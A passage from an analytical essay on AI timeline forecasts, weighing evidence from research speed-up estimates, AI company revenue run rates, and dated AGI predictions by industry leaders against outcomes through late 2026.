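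Finding someone to measure the speed-up is the harder problem, because outsiders can see only fragments of the evidence. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how many hours of work went into code that OpenAI's engineers had published. The models agreed closely on which contributions were larger, but for the typical contribution the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. An error that large could make a 2x speed-up look like 5x, which would move the forecast for the AC ten months earlier.

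The companies have better data, but they also have an interest in the answer. A high figure helps Anthropic sell coding tools. But Anthropic also treats a doubling of its overall rate of progress as a warning sign in its safety assessments, so a high figure could bring it more scrutiny. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, it reported both the 4x figure from its staff and its own judgement that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace. Both can be true, because research also depends on compute. Kwa calculates that doubling research progress would take an uplift of about 3.5x.

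Greenblatt would like a third party to question staff and managers at several companies using the same definitions. METR suggests asking managers how much their employees gain, since managers may be less biased.

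## Revenue: the condition outsiders can check most easily

Outsiders can often find out how much money a company takes in, but they can rarely measure how much AI speeds up its programmers. Most of the revenue figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. A company that earns $5 billion in a month has a run rate of $60 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo track AI companies' revenue because they consider it a decent indicator of how much real-world value AI provides. A developer can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but customers judge it on their own work and pay only if it helps.

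A stall in revenue could slow AI progress as well as signal a slowdown, because revenue pays for the next round of computing power. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projects that the leading company's compute will cost $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. It projects revenue of $14 billion, $45 billion and $140 billion in those years, enough to cover the compute bill from 2026. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach $56 billion in 2027, and investors would have to supply the other $44 billion or the company would have to buy less compute.

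People who disagree about timelines can agree that revenue is a useful measure. In a 2025 podcast, Ege Erdil compared forecasts with Barnett, when both were researchers at Epoch AI. Erdil had the longer timelines, with a median of about 30 years for AI that could do any remote job, down from 40 in late 2023. He said the most informative evidence of the past year was that he had been too pessimistic about revenue, which he considered much more objective than progress in mathematics. In 2023 he had guessed that the leading companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. By the time of the podcast, he expected this in 2028 or 2029.

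### Whose revenue the forecasters meant

Aschenbrenner made his forecast in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. OpenAI's revenue run rate had reportedly gone from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, "roughly a doubling every 6 months". He asked when "a big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" would reach a $100 billion run rate from AI. "Very naively extrapolating" the doublings from $10 billion in early 2025, he estimated mid-2026. The threshold was for a single company, of a kind that already earned $100 billion to $300 billion a year in total.

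The date is earlier than his trend implies. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so revenue of $10 billion in early 2025 would reach $100 billion in autumn 2026. Starting from the reported $2 billion in February 2024, revenue would not reach $100 billion until December 2026.

AI 2027 also refers to one company, the fictional OpenBrain, which stands for whichever company is ahead. If Google or Meta took the lead, Dean would count only its AI revenue. The group's documents give different figures for OpenBrain's annual revenue run rate at the end of 2026. Dean's text gives $50 billion, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later gave $55 billion. If the $45 billion for 2026 and the $140 billion for 2027 are calendar-year totals, smooth growth between them implies about $75 billion.

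FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of AI 2027, worked out how OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027, as the scenario describes. It examined how long the fastest-growing companies had taken to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion. Four years would be a record, but the record time had been falling. FutureSearch (2025) forecast much less for the real OpenAI, a run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion.

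In a footnote to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt wrote that he expected "annualized AI company revenue" of around $100 billion by the start of May 2027. He didn't specify whether he meant one company or all of them. He gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only a 6% chance of coming true, so he expected this much revenue even if that prediction failed.

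Sam Altman made a similar forecast for OpenAI when the investor Brad Gerstner asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied (Fortune, 2025). He also suggested that revenue would reach $100 billion by 2027. SiliconANGLE (2025) concluded that he was talking about run rates, which are well above annual revenue when a company is growing this fast. If revenue triples over a year, the run rate at the end is about 1.65 times what the company earned during the year.

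| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | By when | Whose revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | $100 billion run rate | Mid-2026 | One big tech company, from AI |
| Dean | April 2025 | $50 billion run rate | End of 2026 | The leading AI company |
| Dean | April 2025 | $140 billion a year | 2027 | The leading AI company |
| FutureSearch | May 2025 | $39 billion run rate | Mid-2027 | OpenAI |
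| Altman | October 2025 | $100 billion, probably a run rate | 2027 | OpenAI |
| Greenblatt | Late 2025 | About $100 billion run rate | May 2027 | Not specified |

### What the companies have earned

Delisle's June 2025 audit found that revenue was the weakest of Aschenbrenner's measures. Microsoft and OpenAI had both passed $10 billion, but Delisle estimated Aschenbrenner's path at $20 billion to $40 billion by December, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still well short of that. OpenAI then finished the year at about $20 billion, at the bottom of that range and slightly above the $18 billion that AI 2027 had projected. Participants in a forecasting survey had underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

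Growth sped up in 2026. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, published by Epoch AI in August, give these run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic combined:

| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7x |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5x |

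Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. By the end of September it was "approaching $50 billion", according to FutureSearch, and OpenAI projected $70 billion for the end of the year, which would require 40% growth in three months.

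Growth showed some signs of slowing within 2026. The combined run rate was about $55 billion at the end of March, so it had been doubling about every three and a half months. The next doubling took a little over four months. You and Bye warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since the dates and amounts are uncertain, and growth was still faster than in 2025.

Anthropic passed AI 2027's revenue figures of $50 billion and $55 billion at least five months early. One of AI 2027's graders said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than when they had graded it. OpenAI passed FutureSearch's median revenue forecast for mid-2027 about ten months early, and OpenAI's own projection for December 2026 equals the top of that forecast's 80% interval.

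Aschenbrenner's forecast missed its date. A month after his deadline, even the highest figure, Anthropic's, was about a third below $100 billion, and Anthropic is not the kind of company he had in mind. Microsoft, which he did name, had AI revenue of about $37 billion, according to *Am I Meant To Be Impressed* from Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the industry. The newsletter attributes more than 70% of this to OpenAI, which rents computing power from Microsoft, and that would leave at most about $11 billion from everyone else.

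A more generous reading would count any AI company's revenue. At the end of July 2026, Aschenbrenner's trend was at about $60 billion, slightly below Anthropic's figure. If Anthropic's revenue only tripled each year from then on, it would reach $100 billion in December 2026. If it doubled each year, it would get there in March 2027. So he was probably off by six to nine months on the speed, and further off on which companies would earn the money.

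How well Greenblatt's forecast is holding up depends on what he meant by "AI company revenue". The combined revenue of the two largest developers passed $100 billion about nine months earlier than he forecast. If he meant the revenue of one company, Anthropic would need to grow only about 1.8-fold a year to reach $100 billion by May 2027.

### How the two companies count sales

The combined figure mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud company, OpenAI records only the share it receives, while Anthropic records the full price. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, OpenAI records $80 in revenue and Anthropic records $100.

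If half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud companies on these invented terms, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's run rate from $65 billion to $58.5 billion. The combined total would fall from $105 billion to $98.5 billion, just under a threshold it would otherwise pass. The growth rate would stay the same unless the share of sales through cloud companies changed. A condition stated as a growth rate is therefore safer than one stated as a dollar amount, as long as the company doesn't change its method.

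Big tech companies are harder to judge, because AI can raise their revenue without appearing as a separate product. Epoch AI, for example, excludes Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models through Copilot and gains to Google Search from AI-written summaries. Including them would raise the total, but it would require estimating what Google would have earned without AI and would risk counting the same sale at both Microsoft and OpenAI.

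More reliable revenue figures may be coming. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, as FutureSearch notes, and listed companies have to publish audited accounts.

### From revenue to an Automated Coder

The revenue method that the AI Futures Project added in August 2026 relates the leading developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

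revenue = current revenue × 10^((ECI − current ECI) / 15)

Each point therefore corresponds to about 17% more revenue. In August the group put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, which would mean revenue growing tenfold each year. Because the forecast uses the index instead of the calendar, it can change if data centre construction slows or AI speeds up its own development.

Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expect growth to slow soon and assume 5x to 7x a year at present. Their formula leaves out other influences on revenue, such as how much compute a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on each sale, so they adjust for these by judgement. If the index continues to rise by 15 points a year, their assumption means that revenue will grow tenfold for every 18 to 21 points or so, instead of every 15.

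They then have to guess how much the leading company would be earning when it had just built an Automated Coder (AC), a threshold they consider less clear than the one for uplift. One sign Kokotajlo named in April, AI coding revenue on course to pass the combined income of all software engineers, suggests a possible scale. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Patel and Dean calculate that 27 million engineers paying $1,000 a month each would bring in $324 billion a year, which they estimate is 10% to 20% of the engineers' salaries. That implies total salaries of $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion.

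The next table shows how many years the leading company would take to reach $1 trillion, an illustrative threshold, starting from Anthropic's $65 billion in July 2026. It also includes a lower and a higher threshold for comparison.

| Annual growth | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3x | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2x | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

With a threshold of $1 trillion, the date moves from early 2028 to early 2029 if annual growth slows from 6x to 3x, and to mid-2030 if it slows to 2x. The threshold matters less when growth is fast. Raising it from $500 billion to $3 trillion delays the date by one year at 6x growth, but by more than two and a half years at 2x.

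Even doubling revenue every year would be extraordinary for a company of this size. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, according to You and Bye. Revenue growth could therefore delight investors and still be slow enough that someone with short timelines ought to add two years to their forecast.

### When sales and abilities separate

Revenue can keep growing after AI has stopped improving, because most potential customers have not adopted it yet. Suppose 10% of them use today's models and the number doubles every year. If progress stopped now, revenue could still grow eightfold over three years, and someone watching only sales would not notice the stall until the fourth year.

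You and Bye think that if the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion in the next year and progress then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. A trillion dollars in sales would not by itself show that anyone had built an AC.

A new product can cause a temporary surge in revenue growth. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023 after launching ChatGPT, but its growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye think the surge of 2026 might fade in the same way. They link it to coding agents, which became much more useful around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. How long rapid growth lasts would then depend on how many similar advances follow, such as agents that handle large projects or office work outside programming.

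AI 2027's own record shows that by the summer of 2026, revenue was ahead of the scenario but the speed-up from AI in software research was behind it. A given amount of revenue has therefore come with less research automation than the scenario predicted. This is a reason to raise the revenue threshold for an AC, which would partly offset the effect of the faster revenue growth.

Revenue can also lag behind abilities. In Dean's projection, the leading company moves compute away from customers and towards its own research as its models improve. If compute is scarce, sales could disappoint just when AI research is speeding up most. Competition could also reduce revenue by forcing prices down. AI 2027 could still be right after a weak year for revenue in 2027, but this defence would need evidence that the company had moved its compute.

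How much a revenue shortfall counts also depends on how someone expects AI to transform the economy. Erdil and Barnett both think most of the value will come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy, so low revenue would be direct evidence against the transformation they expect. In AI 2027, the decisive work happens inside one company. An AI that automated research there could matter enormously before it brought in much revenue, so revenue is a less direct test of that forecast.

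An example with invented numbers shows how these objections change the evidence. Suppose again that someone gives 60% to "fast" and 40% to "slow", and watches whether the leading company's revenue at least triples in the next year. Because adoption continues, this has a 70% chance even under "slow", and a 95% chance under "fast". If revenue triples, the probability of "fast" rises only from 60% to 67%. If it does not, the probability falls to 20%. Now suppose the company might divert compute to research, so that the chance of tripling under "fast" is only 80%. A failure to triple then lowers the probability of "fast" only to 50%. In both cases, tripled revenue is weak evidence for short timelines, and a failure to triple is strong evidence against them only if the company was still trying to sell as much as it could.

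Aschenbrenner, Dean and Greenblatt did not say how a revenue shortfall would change their timelines. The AI Futures Project's assumptions could be used to estimate the change, though the project has not proposed this. If the leading company's revenue grew 6x a year, its run rate would be about $390 billion in July 2027. If it grew 3x, the run rate would be $195 billion, and with the illustrative $1 trillion threshold, the date for an AC would be about a year later. The index could help explain a result that low. If it had risen by only about 7 points instead of 15, slower progress in the models would account for the slower sales under the formula. If it had risen by the full 15, the forecaster would have to look for another cause, such as prices or a shortage of compute for customers.

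## Dated predictions by AI company leaders

The heads of the AI companies see evidence on compute, task length, programmer speed-up and revenue before outsiders do, and several of them have put dates on their predictions. A dated prediction can fail publicly, so it can serve as a refutation condition, though how well it does so depends on its wording.

### Anthropic's prediction in several wordings

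In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House on its plan for AI. Anthropic worded its forecast more strongly on its website than in the document it submitted, and attributed the stronger wording to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is more cautious. The table also gives the probabilities that Greenblatt tentatively inferred from each kind of phrase.

| Where | Wording | Probability, as Greenblatt reads it |
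|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer | Perhaps over 25% |
| Anthropic (2025), the submission | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Perhaps over 25% |
| Anthropic's website, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Over 50% |
| The submission again | It "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029 | Perhaps 80% |

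The probability Anthropic meant affects how much a missed prediction should lower confidence in its view. Suppose someone has 60% confidence in Anthropic's view and 40% in Greenblatt's, which was that powerful AI had a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. If it does not arrive by then, their confidence in Anthropic's view should fall to 44% if Anthropic meant a 50% chance, but only to 54% if Anthropic meant 25%.

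Greenblatt assumed a 50% probability. He agreed that one miss at those odds should not change anyone's views very much, and wished that Anthropic had also predicted what would happen along the way. The submission does include one such prediction, that by 2027 training a single frontier model will need computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. On rough assumptions about present chips, a cluster of that size could do 10^26 operations in about a day, and Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that to train. Unless the models of 2027 are far larger, Anthropic overestimated the power that training would need.

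### What powerful AI would have to automate

Anthropic defines powerful AI as having the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner and being able to work alone for weeks, use every digital tool that a person can, and control laboratory equipment. Amodei adds in his essay that a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says the AI could, for example, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.

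These descriptions do not say whose jobs the AI could take over. In an essay for Redwood Research in late 2025, Greenblatt inferred three things that such a system should be able to do:

- run AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do virtually all the remote work of scientific research at any one company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States.

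He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. This allows extra time, since he takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months. He considers automated AI research the minimum, and expects that employees of the AI companies can judge it fairly easily. Outsiders might have to wait longer if a company did not release its best model.

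Greenblatt wrote these conditions, and Anthropic is not committed to them. He asked to be corrected if he had misread the company.

### The path to March 2027

To test the prediction before July 2027, Greenblatt worked out what should happen beforehand if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. He started from the AI 2027 scenario, which reaches a comparable system in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, so he compressed its remaining 27 months or so into 17, roughly 60% of their original length.

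| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | The starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Succeeds at most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Succeeds at most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Succeeds at most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | No figure needed | Automates research engineering |
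| February 2027 | No figure needed | Automates AI research |
| March 2027 | No figure needed | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower than this path. He forecast that by December 2026, AI would speed up engineers by 1.75x and complete tasks that take nearly a day, much like what the path showed for March 2026.

His 6% estimate rested mainly on trends. Extrapolating METR's time horizons to the end of 2026 gave 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3 hours at 80%, on tasks that are easier to check than most real work. He also thought partial automation would help less than people hoped, because making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 below 50% even if AI had fully automated engineering by December.

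The objection he took most seriously was that AI had been almost useless as a software agent 18 months before, so the trends covered too short a period to trust, and anyone looking only at the pace could imagine automated engineering after another 18 months. This made him less certain, and he gave more weight to the possibility that engineers would become over ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

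He then said how each side should respond to what happened in 2026.

| Outcome in 2026 | Greenblatt's own response | What he thinks Anthropic should do |
|---|---|---|
| About what he expects | Slightly longer timelines, and a lower chance of automated AI research before 2029 | Admit the error, trust trends more and be more conservative |
| On the path through June | Much shorter timelines, with a median of mid-2029 for automated AI research | Become somewhat more confident |
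| Between the two | Shorter timelines | Longer timelines |
| Slower than he expects | Longer timelines | An even larger change than in the first case |

He also gave probabilities in advance for the fast outcome, with a 15% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 and a 50% chance by the start of 2031. Few people in this debate have committed to such precise predictions. The third row is also unusual, because the same evidence should bring the two sides closer together.

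### How 2026 compared with the path

At first, progress was close to the path. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering by 1.75x, almost exactly the path's figure for March and the figure he had expected for December. Task lengths also looked close to the path. Greenblatt had proposed halving METR's 50% horizons to convert them to tasks inside a company. By that method, METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 becomes about six hours of internal work, not far short of a day.

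The later steps are harder to judge. Thomas Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up among Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter was 2.5x, a little below the path's figure for June. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This does not rule out the 5x speed-up that the path required in September, because Greenblatt guessed in his Redwood Research essay on Mythos that human labour would have to go about five times as fast to double overall AI progress.

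The direct evidence on task length is much worse for Anthropic's prediction. On the predicted path, AI would succeed by September at most tasks that take an engineer many months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that their success rate without human help on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

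OpenAI's staff may have set some impossible tasks, and Anthropic's agents may be better, but neither could plausibly explain a gap between hours and months. One of Greenblatt's examples can be compared fairly closely with OpenAI's figures. He wrote that by June 2026, AI on the path should usually succeed at writing efficient software to run a large model on an unfamiliar chip. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved code for running and serving models.

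Anthropic published a more favourable number in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work kept growing at that rate, the share would be about 92% in February 2027, the path's date for automated AI research.

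That extrapolation deserves little trust. It uses two points, and the estimates come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also led this work under human supervision, and the last few per cent may be the hardest. According to Globaia, a website that summarises METR's inquiry at Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

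Claude's research judgement has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested Claude on difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step was as good as or better than the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The experiment tested the choice of a single step, which requires much less than running a project.

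AI has clearly met one part of Amodei's description. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) shows how few people expected this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

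The proof is strong evidence for the "unsolved theorems" prediction in Amodei's essay. It is weaker evidence about Greenblatt's three conditions, because Alpöge guided the approach and because a computer can check every step of a proof but cannot check a choice of research programme that way.

The deadline is still seven months away, so the prediction has not failed. But the path required AI to automate research engineering by December 2026, and OpenAI's October figures make that very unlikely. Progress in 2026 fell between Greenblatt's forecast and the path. By his rules, he should have shortened his timelines and Anthropic should have lengthened its own. Anthropic's public emphasis did not shift toward longer timelines. *When AI builds itself*, its June essay, says that AI capable of designing its own successor is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.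 It treats a stall in the trend as the least likely of three futures.

### Ninety per cent of the code

The deadlines in one of Amodei's predictions have passed. In March 2025 he said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still decide what the software should do and how to design it.

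The period covered by the prediction ended in September 2025. That month Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei answered that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

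Greenblatt examined these statements in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Drawing partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, he estimated that AI was writing about half of the code merged into the company's shared software, and 90% on only a minority of teams. He thought the share was probably nearer 90% if it included every useful line, even in scripts that people run once and throw away. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, was more careful than Amodei, telling NPR that Claude Code wrote most of the code but declining to give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025).

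For the industry as a whole, the prediction failed by a wide margin. When The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction that autumn, Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of many forecasts, called the prediction "False in the relevant sense".

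At Anthropic, the prediction came true late. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Cherny announced in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. The company-wide share was about 80% in June, and Infobae reported in October that a securities filing put it at over 90% for September. Anthropic therefore passed the threshold about 15 to 18 months after the prediction, instead of three to six. Even Greenblatt had guessed it would take only 9 to 15 months.

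Greenblatt also worked out how much the missed prediction should count. He read Amodei as giving a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. He thought his own forecast would have given failure a little more than twice that probability, an advantage of a little over one bit. Someone who had trusted both equally on this question should then have favoured Greenblatt by about two to one.

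The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day. Now she merges 50 of her own and 450 from an AI, so the AI writes 90% of her code. If the AI's 450 lines are worth only as much as 70 of her old ones, her daily output is worth 120 old lines, a speed-up of 1.2x. The AI's code can be good and still add this little, because it may do jobs that nobody would have thought worth an engineer's time. One reader objected that so small a gain would require a collapse in the quality of merged code, and expected at least 4x once AI wrote 90%.

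The number also depends on what counts as code. Amodei's forecast would have left much less room for argument in October 2025 if he had specified merged lines of code, a single company and an outside judge. He specified none of these, and did not say what he would conclude if he was wrong. Greenblatt was more troubled by the failure to admit the miss than by the overly aggressive forecast. He feared that Anthropic would treat its forecast of powerful AI the same way in 2027.

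### OpenAI's research intern and AI researcher

OpenAI set dates for AI that does AI research. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Altman described plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the second date as March 2028. He called the dates internal goals and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". A company can set a goal without believing it will meet it, so a missed goal would be weaker evidence than a failed forecast.

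On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. By August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for each workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

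Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result. It also objects that most of the evidence is about spending. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1-workday figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

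Whether OpenAI met the goal depends on what "carry out" means, because the definition doesn't specify a success rate. Agents that finish 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves probably finish a smaller share of tasks that take days. They do better with help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the announcement involved at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so OpenAI's claim is defensible, but a critic could use the same data to argue that the company missed its goal.

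The goal for 2028 is much more demanding. Fortune (2026) reports that the system should be able to set its own research questions, and Harvey describes one that handles entire projects. OpenAI's data on how its staff use agents show that agents are still far from this goal. Between January and August 2026, they took on more of every kind of research activity, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

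OpenAI's success rates could provide an earlier check, though the company has not proposed one. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the odds of success without help grew 3.6-fold in the seven months from March to October 2026. At that pace, the success rate would be about 83% in October 2027 and 92% in March 2028. A rate still near 50% in October 2027 would be a good reason to expect the researcher to arrive late. A rate of 83% would be less informative, since an agent could complete day-long tasks reliably and still be unable to choose a worthwhile project.

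### Hassabis and Legg

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he expected AGI within two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes the remark to an interview in the Wall Street Journal's magazine and notes that the company still has several technical limits to overcome. In spring 2025, Hassabis was among the chief executives who predicted AGI within five years, or by spring 2030. His new forecast, late 2028 to late 2029, falls in the later part of that period.

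Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across the full range of abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* describes the "Einstein Test" Hassabis proposed for it. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The test sets a clear standard for originality, because the model could not have read the answer, but it would be difficult to run. Much less text survives from before 1911 than companies now use for training, so a model might fail for lack of data. A single later document in the training text could also reveal the answer. And since almost no human physicist could have passed, failure would not show that an AI fell short of ordinary human thinking. The test could help confirm that AGI had arrived, but Hassabis did not set a date by which failure would change his forecast.

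Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, predicts a less demanding milestone that he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and said he would not be surprised if it had not happened by then. In November 2026, Digg reported that he gave minimal AGI a better than even chance before 2028, provisionally 65%.

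Legg's proposed test would use a broad set of cognitive tasks. Once an AI matched people on all of them, others would look for other tasks that people could do and the AI could not. If they found none despite serious effort, he would call the system AGI. This gives sceptics a role in the judging, but they would need access to the system and an agreed time limit.

Legg's forecast is the easiest of the leaders' AGI forecasts to score, because it has both a probability and a near date. A reader might give 60% to Legg's view and 40% to that of a sceptic who puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 10%. If 2027 ends without minimal AGI, the reader's confidence in Legg's view should fall to 37%. With his older figure of 50%, it would have fallen only to 45%, so a miss would now be stronger evidence against his view.

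### What would change the leaders' minds

Amodei has answered this question most fully, in two interviews with Patel. In 2023 Patel asked him what the cause would be if scaling levelled off before AI reached human level. Amodei named two practical problems, a shortage of data and a shortage of compute, but said he would not bet on either. If the scaling laws stopped holding, he would suspect that the network's architecture was wrong. He said he would be very surprised if scaling stopped for any other reason. Like Kaplan, he looked first for a problem that engineers might fix.

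By February 2026 he was putting the chance of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within ten years at about 90%, and he thought there was roughly an even chance that it would take only one to three years. Most of his remaining doubt was about outside disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. His one basic doubt about the technology was whether AI would become good at work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

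That doubt could become a test of his prediction. METR has found that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. If they stopped improving on such tasks while their mathematics and coding kept getting better, he would have more reason for doubt. He did not say how large the gap would have to be, or how long it would have to last. The ten-year figure is also more cautious than his February 2025 view that AI of this kind would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030.

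When reports of a slowdown in pretraining appeared in November 2024, Sam Altman posted that "there is no wall", denying that scaling had stalled. He did not say in the post what would count as a stall.

The next table applies the five-part test to the dated predictions themselves.

| Prediction | Quantity and threshold | Date | Judge | Consequence of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Nobel-level ability in most fields, with no measure | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | None |
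| Amodei: AI writes the code | 90%, without saying which code | September 2025 | None | None |
| OpenAI: research intern | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days, with no success rate | September 2026 | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI: AI researcher | Whole research projects, with no success rate | March 2028 | None named | None |
| Hassabis: AGI | The full range of human cognition | 2028 or 2029 | None | None |
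| Legg: minimal AGI | What people can typically do | Before 2028 | People searching for failures | None |

The leaders all dated their predictions, but none said what would follow if they turned out to be wrong. Greenblatt's conditions supply most of what is missing from the first row, but he could only recommend to Anthropic what should follow if the prediction failed.

### Incentives and track records

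Public belief that AGI is near helps company leaders attract investors, customers and staff. Greenblatt argues that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate progress and to claim afterwards that its predictions were basically right. He thinks it also has an incentive not to exaggerate, because its plan for reducing catastrophic risks depends partly on the public trusting what it says about AI's abilities.

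Company leaders' predictions over the past two years have been more accurate than the charge of hype suggests. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and most AI experts had expected too little. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd has some stake in this finding, since he argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also scored his own forecasts and found that most of his errors came from expecting slower progress than occurred.

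The 90% prediction fits the upper end of Todd's rule, since the predicted six months turned out to be 15 to 18. If the rule also held for Anthropic's two-year forecast, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. OpenAI's automated researcher could arrive as late as the start of 2033. However, the rule comes from short-term forecasts, many of them about things a benchmark can measure. A forecast of automated research has to include the parts of the work that are hardest to measure, where errors could be larger.

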